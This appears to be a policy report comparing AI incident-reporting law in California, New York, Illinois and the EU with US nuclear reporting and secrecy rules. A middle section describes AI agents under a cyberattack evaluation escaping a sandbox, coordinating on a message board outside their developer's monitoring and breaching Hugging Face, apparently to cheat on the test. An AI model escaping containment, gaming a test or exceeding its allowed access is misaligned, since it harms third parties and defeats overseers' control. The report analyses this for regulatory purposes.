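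Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may also send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't list any reasons in favour of sharing. Other developers and customers are not on the list of recipients, so a rival with the same weakness would need to learn of it some other way.

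Illinois uses almost the same test. New York's test is more favourable to sharing. Its office should weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other bodies, while it "may" consider the same four risks. The difference could matter in a case like Report W, because the federal government has more experience dealing with foreign intelligence services than a state office does.

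From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first report is not yet due, and in August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its online list of agency reports, showed no filing. The list has a column for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read this one. How much they could learn from it, and whether anyone could use aggregate figures to hold a developer to account, depends partly on how many incidents qualify, which could be none under the present definitions.

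Developers must publish other documents, such as safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models. A developer may remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the same rules for New York, and Illinois has them too. State lawmakers thus let developers redact public descriptions of how safeguards should work, but limited reports that something has gone wrong to regulators, with a yearly summary.

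From 2028, Illinois law also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether the developer complies with its rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request a copy, but it may also contain redactions, so the auditor could see more than they do.

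### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 tested these definitions. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reports that the attack came through a malicious dataset and involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

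*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and was relying on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

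The public learned of the breach from the victim, and then from a voluntary statement by OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI later said that on 20 July, a day before it told the public, it had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. SB 53 would have given it until 4 August to report the breach to the state, which would not have had to disclose it to anyone. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, and said it was sharing early findings to help defenders.

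Arnold and Llerena doubt that any of the three state laws would have required a report. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth has several conditions, and the breach would have to meet all of them:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the facts public in July didn't reveal whether they had tried to hide it.
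- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because most improvements in capability increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or destruction.

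California officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered the law.

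There is a reasonable case on the other side. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did something close to both. The fourth kind of incident requires evidence of increased risk, so the small amount of damage doesn't rule it out. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. Snow gave his view about two weeks before OpenAI and outside reviewers published detailed findings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had by then told a security conference that the agents collaborated through message boards without human involvement, which is relevant to whether they escaped OpenAI's monitoring.

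The word "deceptive" may be a greater obstacle to this reading than the question of risk. An agent that breaks through a barrier defeats a control but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. A court could treat an unsanctioned message board as concealment, but it would need evidence that the agents were hiding from OpenAI rather than just using a convenient way to communicate. Snow's conclusion is probably right on the wording of the law, though less obviously so than he made it sound.

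Arnold and Llerena also have a broader objection, which applies however a court would decide. A developer can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased, but a report should prompt the investigation that would answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and safety and security failures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they caused no harm. Both invented reports would then have a good chance of qualifying. To keep the burden low, they would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the problem.

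They also point out that OpenAI could have met a reporting requirement with just a date, an explanation of why the event qualified, a few sentences of description and a note that the event involved internal use. None of that would have revealed how secure the sandbox had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, or whether there had been earlier warnings. Outside experts began asking those questions within days because the breach was public. They could not have done so if OpenAI had reported only to the state and Hugging Face had kept quiet.

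### Lawsuit and proposed changes

California has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company on 16 November of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before the attack. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements to consumers and the public. Neither article mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report.

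Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He didn't say in that statement what the other incidents were or how serious they were. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If a few of the 80 were earlier escapes from a sandbox, they would be the kind of near miss that SB 53 mostly does not cover.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would address another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not cover Report J, where a person gets past the safeguards of a public model. Monitoring alone also would not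 provide a report to anyone outside the company.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty on many of the same companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to comply. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's ninth commitment the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

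The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. But signatories to the Code also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, with an initial report due within five days. A stolen model would therefore be reportable before anyone was injured, unlike under the American laws. The Hugging Face breach would also qualify more easily under the Code than under SB 53, because nobody would have to prove deception. Reports J and W would probably still not qualify, because each describes a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited.

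Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, a category defined by how the systems are used. Reports under Article 73 generally go to national market surveillance authorities. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and information that bears on public or national security. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) still allows them to exchange this information with countries that have made confidentiality agreements with the Commission and member states. A US agency could in principle learn from the Commission about a failure at an American company that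 no US state law required the company to report. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to set up such an arrangement.

The public gets less information. The Code calls for signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective, which resembles the American approach to published documents. The Code doesn't call for a public version of an incident report.

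Most other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Federal action against state laws

The federal government has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 it has not overridden these three. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement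 under which federal regulation would implicitly displace conflicting state laws. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

The administration has also opposed new state bills. A Utah proposal would have required safety incidents to be reported to a state office within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

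Congress could make larger changes. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 23 July, covers developers above the same computing threshold as the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text has not appeared. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take.

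The term "more protective" is hard to apply to confidentiality. A state that publishes redacted incident reports protects the public's ability to judge developers, while a state that withholds them may protect the public from attackers. If Congress adopts Trahan's approach without defining the term, courts may have to decide which policy is more protective.

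## Which nuclear reports are published, and which are withheld?

US nuclear regulation tries to protect the public both by publishing information and by withholding it. Similar rules require nuclear plants to report many safety faults and security weaknesses to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC publishes the safety reports but withholds security details, because a 1980 law requires it to keep some security information from the public.

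### What plants report about safety

A licensee, which is a company that holds an NRC licence, usually reports a serious safety problem twice: by telephone within hours and in writing within 60 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, which lawyers cite as 10 CFR 50.72, sets the deadlines for the telephone call:

- one hour if the plant declares an emergency, or if its operators depart from the operating limits in its licence to deal with one
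- four hours if, for example, those limits force the reactor to shut down, the automatic protection system stops a running reactor, or the company plans a news release about an event that affects public health and safety
- eight hours if, for example, the plant or one of its principal safety barriers is "seriously degraded", or if a fault could have kept a system from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat or containing its radioactivity

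The principal barriers are the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. A plant must report a seriously degraded barrier even if nothing has leaked and nobody is hurt. It must also report a safety system that would have failed in an emergency, even if none occurred. The state AI laws, by contrast, mostly require a report only after an injury.

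A plant's operator need not report the failure of a single component if backup equipment in the same system could have done the job. But once the operator has reported an event, it must keep the NRC informed while the event lasts. It must say whether conditions are getting worse, whether its protective measures are working, and what it doesn't understand about how the plant is behaving, so it can't postpone the call until it has an explanation.

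The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced these duties for events of little or no safety significance. The agency continued to require reports it might need to maintain safety or "respond to heightened public concern". The second purpose probably explains why a planned news release is enough to require a call.

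The written account is a Licensee Event Report, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, or 10 CFR 50.73, prescribes its contents. Suppose that a plant tests its two emergency diesel generators on 1 March and neither starts. The generators run the cooling pumps if the outside electricity supply fails, so this fault could have prevented the plant from removing heat from the reactor. The plant telephones the NRC within eight hours. Its engineers then trace both failures to the same model of relay. The written report is due by 30 April and must include:

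- what happened, with dates and approximate times
- the cause of each failure, how the part failed and how the plant discovered it
- the manufacturer and model number of the relay
- how long the plant took to return the generators to service
- what other equipment could have done the same work
- similar earlier events at the plant
- what the company will do to prevent another failure

If only one generator had failed, the plant would not have had to make the eight-hour call for that fault. It would generally still have had to file a written report if the generator had been out of service for longer than the licence allows.

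The narrative must be clear to readers who know how nuclear plants work but don't know this one. These readers include engineers at other plants, who can use the model number to look for the same relay in their own generators. The report also covers nearly all of the seven fields in Reports J and W, including the most dangerous one, how the weakness works.

The NRC posts the telephone notifications on its website and puts the written reports in ADAMS, its online document library. Neither reporting rule requires this, but NRC records are generally public unless an exemption applies, and an ordinary equipment failure doesn't usually qualify for one. The NRC's 2026 rules for new types of reactor also require an immediate notification and a written report within 60 days.

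### The power to withhold security information

Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in June 1980. The section, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of Safeguards Information, or SGI. This is information that specifically identifies a company's detailed measures in one of three areas:

- guarding and accounting for special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
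- guarding other radioactive material, in quantities that the NRC considers significant
- guarding equipment that is vital to a plant's safety, including the location of that equipment

Information on a covered subject is SGI only if the NRC also determines that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on the common defence and security "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". A report fails this test if it would embarrass a company or frighten the neighbours but give no real help to a thief or saboteur.

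Section 147 doesn't define "significantly" or specify what the NRC should compare the increased likelihood with, which matters when some of the information is already in circulation. A neighbouring section gives the Secretary of Energy a similar power over the nation's atomic defence programmes and lets the Secretary consider how likely an attack would be if the information had never been available. Section 147 has no such provision. One could therefore argue that the NRC should count only the extra danger from a new disclosure, which would be small if attackers could already find the same facts elsewhere.

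Congress also limited this power. The NRC must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect health, safety and security. It can't use the Atomic Energy Act to prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, and section 147 doesn't authorize it to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. When it issues a new rule or order under the section, it must report to Congress, identifying the information it means to protect, explaining the danger of disclosing it and showing that the restrictions are the minimum needed.

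The NRC also once had to report every quarter on how it had applied its rules and orders under the section. That duty ended on 15 May 2000 under a general law that terminated many periodic reports to Congress. Congress still receives a justification for each new rule, but the section no longer guarantees it a regular account of what the NRC withholds under existing rules. An agency could write a narrow rule and apply it broadly, and the justification wouldn't reveal that.

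Courts can also review a decision that information is SGI. Anyone challenging such a decision can use the review procedure in the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records. A judge considers the question afresh, may inspect the documents in private, and requires the agency to justify its decision. This review is demanding, but it depends on somebody knowing enough about a document to ask for it and having the means to sue.

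"Any person" who breaches the rules, not just a licensee, can face a civil fine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), which introduced the present rules, states that a wilful breach is a felony. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in section 73.21, requires anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it. A plant therefore can't publish its own SGI, but an AI developer in California is free to publish its own incident reports.

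### Corrected and uncorrected weaknesses

Section 73.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists in detail what counts as SGI. The list includes a plant's overall security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations, and the size and weapons of the guard force. Some entries cover only features that members of the public can't easily see, so a watchtower easily visible from a public road isn't secret merely because it is part of the defences.

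An engineering or safety analysis is also SGI if it reveals details of a particular site and disclosing it would meet the same test of significantly increasing the likelihood of theft or sabotage. The NRC can therefore publish the report on the two failed generators and still withhold a study of which equipment a saboteur would have to destroy to release radioactivity.

Paragraph (a)(3) of the section covers inspections, audits, evaluations and investigations, and is the part most relevant to a degraded safeguard. The NRC added uncorrected weaknesses to its categories of SGI in the 2008 rule. It argued that releasing SGI could make defences less of a deterrent and help an adversary plan an attack. Paragraph (a)(3) treats four kinds of content differently.

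| Content | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Details of a physical security system | SGI, whether or not they reveal a weakness |
| An uncorrected defect, weakness or vulnerability | SGI |
| A corrected defect, weakness or vulnerability | Disclosure depends on an assessment |
| General information in a report of an investigation | The NRC may release it after the corrective action is complete, unless another law allows it to withhold the information |

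The first two rows apply to "portions" of a document. If one page of a ten-page inspection report describes a broken alarm, only that page is SGI. That page is redacted, although a reader who sees it blank can guess that the inspectors found something.

Some details of a weakness can remain confidential after it is repaired. Suppose inspectors find that a camera can't see part of a plant's fence, and the plant corrects the weakness by moving the camera. If the inspectors' report explains the blind spot by describing where all the cameras are, that description remains SGI because most of the cameras haven't moved. The NRC could release a sentence stating that the plant had corrected a gap in its camera coverage, but perhaps not the page that explains the gap.

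Even that sentence would have to pass the assessment, which considers factors such as trending analyses and the effect of disclosure on licensees with similar security systems. The second factor matters because a report on one plant's repair could show an intruder where to enter another plant with the same cameras in the same arrangement. A weakness fixed at one site can remain open at another, as with the competitor in Report W that stores its model weights in the same way.

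The term "trending analyses" is less clear, and the paragraph doesn't define it. The concern may be that a series of reports, each harmless by itself, would together show an attacker which kinds of defence tend to fail. But a trend can also be a reason to publish, because the public has more reason to know about an alarm that fails every year at the same plant than about a single lapse.

The paragraph also doesn't say who makes the assessment or set a deadline for it, and its two factors don't include the public's interest in knowing. Nor does it limit how long a weakness may stay uncorrected, so a slow repair prolongs the secrecy. The statutory duty to apply the minimum restrictions should push the NRC towards release once the danger has passed, and a court could enforce that duty. In practice, though, the rule allows the public to learn about a repaired weakness but sets no date by which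 this must happen.

A plant that finds a gap in its fence may post a guard there until a contractor can repair it. The guard is a compensatory measure and may stop an intruder as well as the fence would, but the gap is still "uncorrected" in the ordinary sense of the word. A description of the gap would therefore remain SGI until the repair was finished. This seems sensible, because an intruder who read the description would learn that only one guard stood in the way.

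### Who may see SGI, and when it stops being SGI

Under section 73.22, a person needs an established "need to know", an FBI criminal history check, and a background check that shows they are trustworthy and reliable before they can see SGI. A qualified engineer who has passed both checks still has no right to read the security plan of a plant where they don't work.

The 2008 rule exempts some people from the checks because of their jobs, including federal, state and local officials who plan security or respond to incidents, members of Congress who request safeguards information for oversight, certain foreign representatives, and state employees who evaluate compliance with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security orders. The Commission reasoned that stopping to fingerprint these people would harm inspection and oversight, and could slow communication during an imminent threat.

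The one way a member of the public can gain access is by taking part in a formal NRC proceeding, for instance to oppose a licence. Participants may ask for SGI that bears on the case. The originator of the information decides whether they need to know it, unless the NRC's staff also hold it, in which case the staff decide. The official presiding over the proceeding settles any dispute. An opponent who is given access can challenge a plant's security claims in the hearing but can't repeat the evidence outside it.

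SGI doesn't normally expire after a fixed number of years. A document must leave the category when its contents no longer meet the criteria. Only the NRC, someone with its approval, or someone consulting whoever made the original determination can decide this. They must also make sure that the document wouldn't reveal other SGI if combined with unprotected information. Section 73.22 doesn't require periodic reviews of old documents, so a harmless one could stay secret because nobody has checked whether it still qualifies.

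Shipment schedules are an exception. The schedules and itineraries of particular nuclear shipments are SGI, but the schedules automatically leave the category 10 days after the last shipment in a current series, without anyone having to assess them. The rule works because the danger has a clear end, when the shipment arrives and a thief can no longer intercept it. The 10 days run from the last shipment because the timing of the first could help someone predict the others. Congress protected the disclosure of routes and quantities, so people living near a railway can learn that spent fuel travels past them without learning when the next train is due.

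The rules also prevent secrecy from delaying an urgent warning. Licensees must normally send SGI through approved secure devices or by encrypted email, but section 73.22 makes an exception for "emergency or extraordinary conditions". Security events that plants must report count as extraordinary conditions, so a plant under attack can call the NRC on an ordinary telephone. The drafters accepted a small risk of somebody overhearing the call so that the warning would arrive faster. The exception doesn't cover classified information. A plant without a working secure line must report what it can without revealing classified details, unless NRC emergency managers direct otherwise.

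### What plants report about security

Before 2023, a plant had one hour to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of any physical security event. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that deadline with several, depending on how serious the event is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* (2023), or 10 CFR 73.1200, sets the new deadlines, and the sections after it cover written reports and records. The table compares the main security reporting duties with those for safety.

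| Deadline | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | None | An actual or imminent attack |
| 1 hour | A declared emergency | Theft of nuclear material, serious deliberate damage, or an attempt at either |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the licence requires | An intruder, or a newly found vulnerability that could defeat the plant's protective strategy |
| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier | A security weakness that could let in an intruder and that the plant hasn't compensated for in time |
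| 24 hours | None | A similar weakness that the plant has compensated for in time: recorded by the plant, with no call to the NRC |
| 60 days | Licensee Event Report | Written follow-up report for most events that required a call |

For many weaknesses, a plant has to notify the NRC promptly only if it fails to take compensatory measures in time. If it posts a guard at a broken fence within the time its security plan allows, it only has to note the gap in its own records, but if it posts the guard too late, it must call the NRC. This gives plants a good reason to act quickly and spares the NRC a call about every faulty alarm. It also means that the NRC may not learn of a well-guarded gap until an inspector reads the records. Plants must still report the most serious vulnerabilities, newly found threats to the protective strategy, within four hours, even if they have taken compensatory measures.

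The written follow-up resembles a Licensee Event Report, and power reactors use the same NRC form for both. The follow-up must give the root cause, the equipment affected, any earlier failures of the same kind, the compensatory measures and the date of the repair. A report on a generator fault can therefore look very similar to one on an alarm system fault. The NRC puts the generator report in its public library. If the alarm report contains SGI, the plant must mark it on every page, lock it in a security container when nobody is using it, and transmit it by protected means.

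The security reporting rules give the public no right to see the calls or the follow-up reports. Not every notification has to contain SGI, and the required description of an attack covers only the name of the plant, the type of attack, and whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The NRC could publish that much without describing the defences, although it became more restrictive about security information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A detailed follow-up on an uncorrected weakness is almost certain to contain SGI. The plant's own record of a compensated weakness stays with the plant, so the public wouldn't normally know there was a record to request.

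A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77, requires nuclear power plants to report cyberattacks that harmed, or could have harmed, systems for safety, security or emergency response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise its security rules, states that no licensee has reported anything under 73.77. Licensees have instead reported cyber incidents under the general rules for safety and security events, so a researcher who searched only for 73.77 reports would find none and might wrongly conclude that plants had had no cyber incidents.

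The proposal would remove these special notifications and have plants report under the general rules, depending on which function the incident affected. This could affect what the public sees. Plants would report a cyber incident that disabled a cooling system through the safety channel, whose reports the NRC publishes, but would report one that disabled an alarm through the security channel.

The NRC also proposes to drop the written follow-up for security events that plants must report within 15 minutes or 8 hours. It argues that its staff would promptly go to a plant after an attack and document what happened, and that routine inspections are enough for less serious events. The change would save plants money. But the eight-hour category includes security weaknesses that plants failed to compensate for in time, and the NRC would no longer receive a written account in which the company must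 explain their cause. That would also leave one less document that anyone could release, even in redacted form, after the repair.

The agency announced the proposal on 23 June 2026, under an executive order to reform the NRC and reduce burdens on the industry. In July it extended the public comment period. The existing duties remain in force unless the agency adopts a final rule that changes them.

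### Between classified and public

SGI is one of several categories of information that the NRC keeps from the public. Classified information has the strictest controls. The NRC also withholds material less sensitive than SGI, which it calls security-related information, under 10 CFR 2.390, its general rule on public access to documents.

| Category | Example | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Secret technology for enriching uranium | People with a security clearance and a need to know |
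| SGI | A power plant's security plan, or an uncorrected weakness in its alarms | People with a need to know who pass the SGI checks or are exempt from them |
| SGI with modified handling | Security details for smaller research reactors | The same, with somewhat lighter rules for storage and transmission |
| Security-related information | In some cases, how much radioactive material a company holds compared with its licence limit | People the NRC or the company chooses to share it with |
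| Public information | A Licensee Event Report on a failed generator | Anyone |

The 2008 notice describes safeguards information (SGI) as unclassified, but says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects it more like classified information than like private or commercial information. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC calls the present handling rules "very restrictive" and inconsistent with SGI's unclassified status. It also notes that plants have to defend against non-state attackers, not foreign governments. The proposal would let people view SGI on suitably protected networked computers and discuss it over commercial encrypted services without the NRC first approving the encryption. More engineers could then work with SGI conveniently, but the public still couldn't read it.

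Security-related information has much weaker protection than SGI, despite the similar names. The SGI rules bind everybody who obtains the information, under threat of prosecution. Section 2.390 mainly governs what the NRC itself releases. It treats a company's security information that is neither classified nor SGI much like confidential business information, and it doesn't by itself stop the company from publishing its own. The NRC can also use it to withhold facts that fail the stricter test in section 147, so limiting what counts as SGI doesn't guarantee that everything else becomes public.

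A single event can fall into several of these categories. Suppose an intruder tampers with a reactor's controls and the automatic protection system shuts the reactor down. The plant must report the tampering within one hour and the shutdown within four, and it may report both in one call if it identifies each rule. The NRC can publish that the reactor shut down, when it did so, and which safety systems worked. The intruder's route past the guards is SGI as long as the weakness remains. After the repair, information about the route is subject to an assessment that has no deadline.

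## What can the public learn about security at nuclear plants?

The NRC sends inspectors to check how well nuclear plants are guarded, in addition to relying on the plants' own reports. Before September 2001, people living near a plant could read most of what the inspectors found. Today they can learn that an inspection took place and whether any finding was above the lowest level of significance, but not what the inspectors found.

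### How the results became secret

According to the NRC's 2008 background paper *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*, the agency's earlier practice was to withhold information that needed specific protection, such as SGI, and publish almost everything else about its security inspections. Its website summarized each plant's security findings, so residents could compare their local plant with similar ones.

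After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commissioners who run the NRC changed its policy on releasing information. In 2002 they told staff to withhold information if releasing it would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit" in a potential attack. In May 2004 they adopted a broader test, which covers information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack.

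Suppose an inspector found that some guards had missed a training session. Under the 2002 test, the NRC could probably have published the finding, because an attacker would gain little from it. Under the 2004 test, the NRC could withhold it, because an attacker might find even a small fact about the guards useful. The 2004 test is much broader than the 1980 law's test for safeguards information, which requires that disclosure significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

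In a parallel review, the staff gave the commissioners several options for security inspection results, from returning to the old practice to withholding everything. In March 2004 the commissioners decided to publish nothing about security oversight at individual plants. The staff carried this out in August 2004 by removing all security inspection and assessment results from public access. The blanket rule meant that nobody had to judge whether a particular finding would help an attacker, and it kept weaknesses that plants had already repaired as secret as those still open.

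The commissioners also ordered an annual report to Congress with a public version, which Congress made mandatory in 2005. Over the next few years the commissioners restored a little of the information they had withdrawn. They let staff publish the manual that explains how the NRC assesses plant security, and asked whether publishing the inspection reports was feasible. In April 2006 they approved the release of the reports' cover letters, without specifics about any finding. The NRC also began to tell police and emergency planners promptly when a plant's security performance changed, so the people who would respond to an attack learn more than those who live near the plant.

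### What the NRC shows about one plant

The NRC grades inspection findings at power plants by colour. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. The public can see the exact colour of a safety finding, but for a security finding, the NRC's public table of plant ratings shows only whether it is Green or "greater-than-Green", which covers the other three colours. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 explains that the exact colour could give possible adversaries useful information about a plant's vulnerabilities.

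The greater-than-Green label shows both attackers and residents which plant inspectors found a weakness at, but not how serious it was. A resident might accept a White finding if the plant promised to fix it, but would have good reason to ask whether a plant with a Red finding should keep running. The case for hiding the colour is strongest before the weakness is fixed, but the annual reports don't mention any point after the repair when the colour becomes public.

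The public learns little more from the cover letters. The NRC posts them on its web page *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors* but withholds the details of security findings. A resident can confirm from a letter that inspectors visited, but can't tell from it whether a repair fixed the problem.

### The annual figures

The annual report to Congress has a public part, which gives national totals, and a non-public enclosure, which describes each finding. The NRC (2026) told Congress that it had no classified information to include in the report for 2025. The enclosure is only security-related information, not SGI. The NRC therefore keeps the details of these findings secret under its own policy, not under the strict test that Congress set for SGI.

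The table compares the 2023 totals with those in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 184 | 162 |
| All findings | 168 | 64 |
| Green findings | 161 | 57 |
| Greater-than-Green findings | 2 | 0 |
| Severity Level IV violations | 5 | 5 |
| More serious violations | 0 | 2 |
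| Mock-attack exercises | 35 | 33 |
| Effective exercises | 33 | 30 |
| Indeterminate exercises | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal exercises | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 2 |

The NRC also has a separate scale of severity levels, on which Level IV is the least serious. It uses this scale for all violations at two plants that process highly enriched uranium. It also uses the scale at power plants for violations that the colours don't suit, such as those that were wilful or obstructed the NRC's oversight. A violation more serious than Level IV caused, or could have caused, at least moderate consequences for safety or security.

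In 2025 the mock attacks ran on a three-year cycle. NRC inspectors first studied a site's defences and designed attack scenarios with advice from special-operations troops. Mock attackers then tried to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fought them with simulated weapons while another kept guarding the real plant. The NRC rated an exercise effective if the guards carried out the plant's protective strategy successfully, and marginal if the attackers simulated destroying some, but not all, of the equipment they needed to. It rated an exercise ineffective if the strategy failed, and indeterminate if problems with the exercise itself obscured the result.

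Between 2023 and 2025, inspections fell by 12% and findings by 62%. The NRC attributes much of the latest decline to fewer findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and to a shift towards inspections focused on the greatest risks. A lapse in federal funding also stopped routine security inspections for six weeks in late 2025.

Better security and lighter inspection would both reduce the number of findings. Inspectors completed their access-control procedure at power plants 54 times in 2023 and 53 times in 2025, but the resulting findings fell from 16 to 3. Plants may have improved, but since mid-2025 inspectors have also checked only the minimum number of items each procedure requires, so a completed procedure may now cover less. Lighter sampling can't explain the whole decline, because, judging by the NRC's figures, total findings had already fallen to about 123 in 2024.

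Cybersecurity accounted for most of the findings at power plants, with 94 of 165 in 2023 and 41 of 61 in 2025. The NRC began cybersecurity inspections in 2022 and expects the number of findings to keep falling as the plants' programmes mature.

### What a resident can infer

The most useful figure for people living near a nuclear power plant is that no power plant had a greater-than-Green finding in 2025. It tells them that NRC inspectors didn't rate any weakness at their plant above Green that year. Inspectors could still have missed a problem, and the figure doesn't cover the two more serious violations, which both occurred at power plants that the public report doesn't name.

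A Green finding can also be worse than "very low significance" suggests. Under the system in place in 2025, a plant that failed a mock attack received a Green finding, as happened after all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025. The NRC has some reason to be cautious about these results, because simulated weapons and pauses can distort them. It also requires compensatory measures until the plant has corrected a weakness. Still, a resident can't tell from a Green rating whether the plant had a minor lapse in paperwork or failed to stop the mock attackers.

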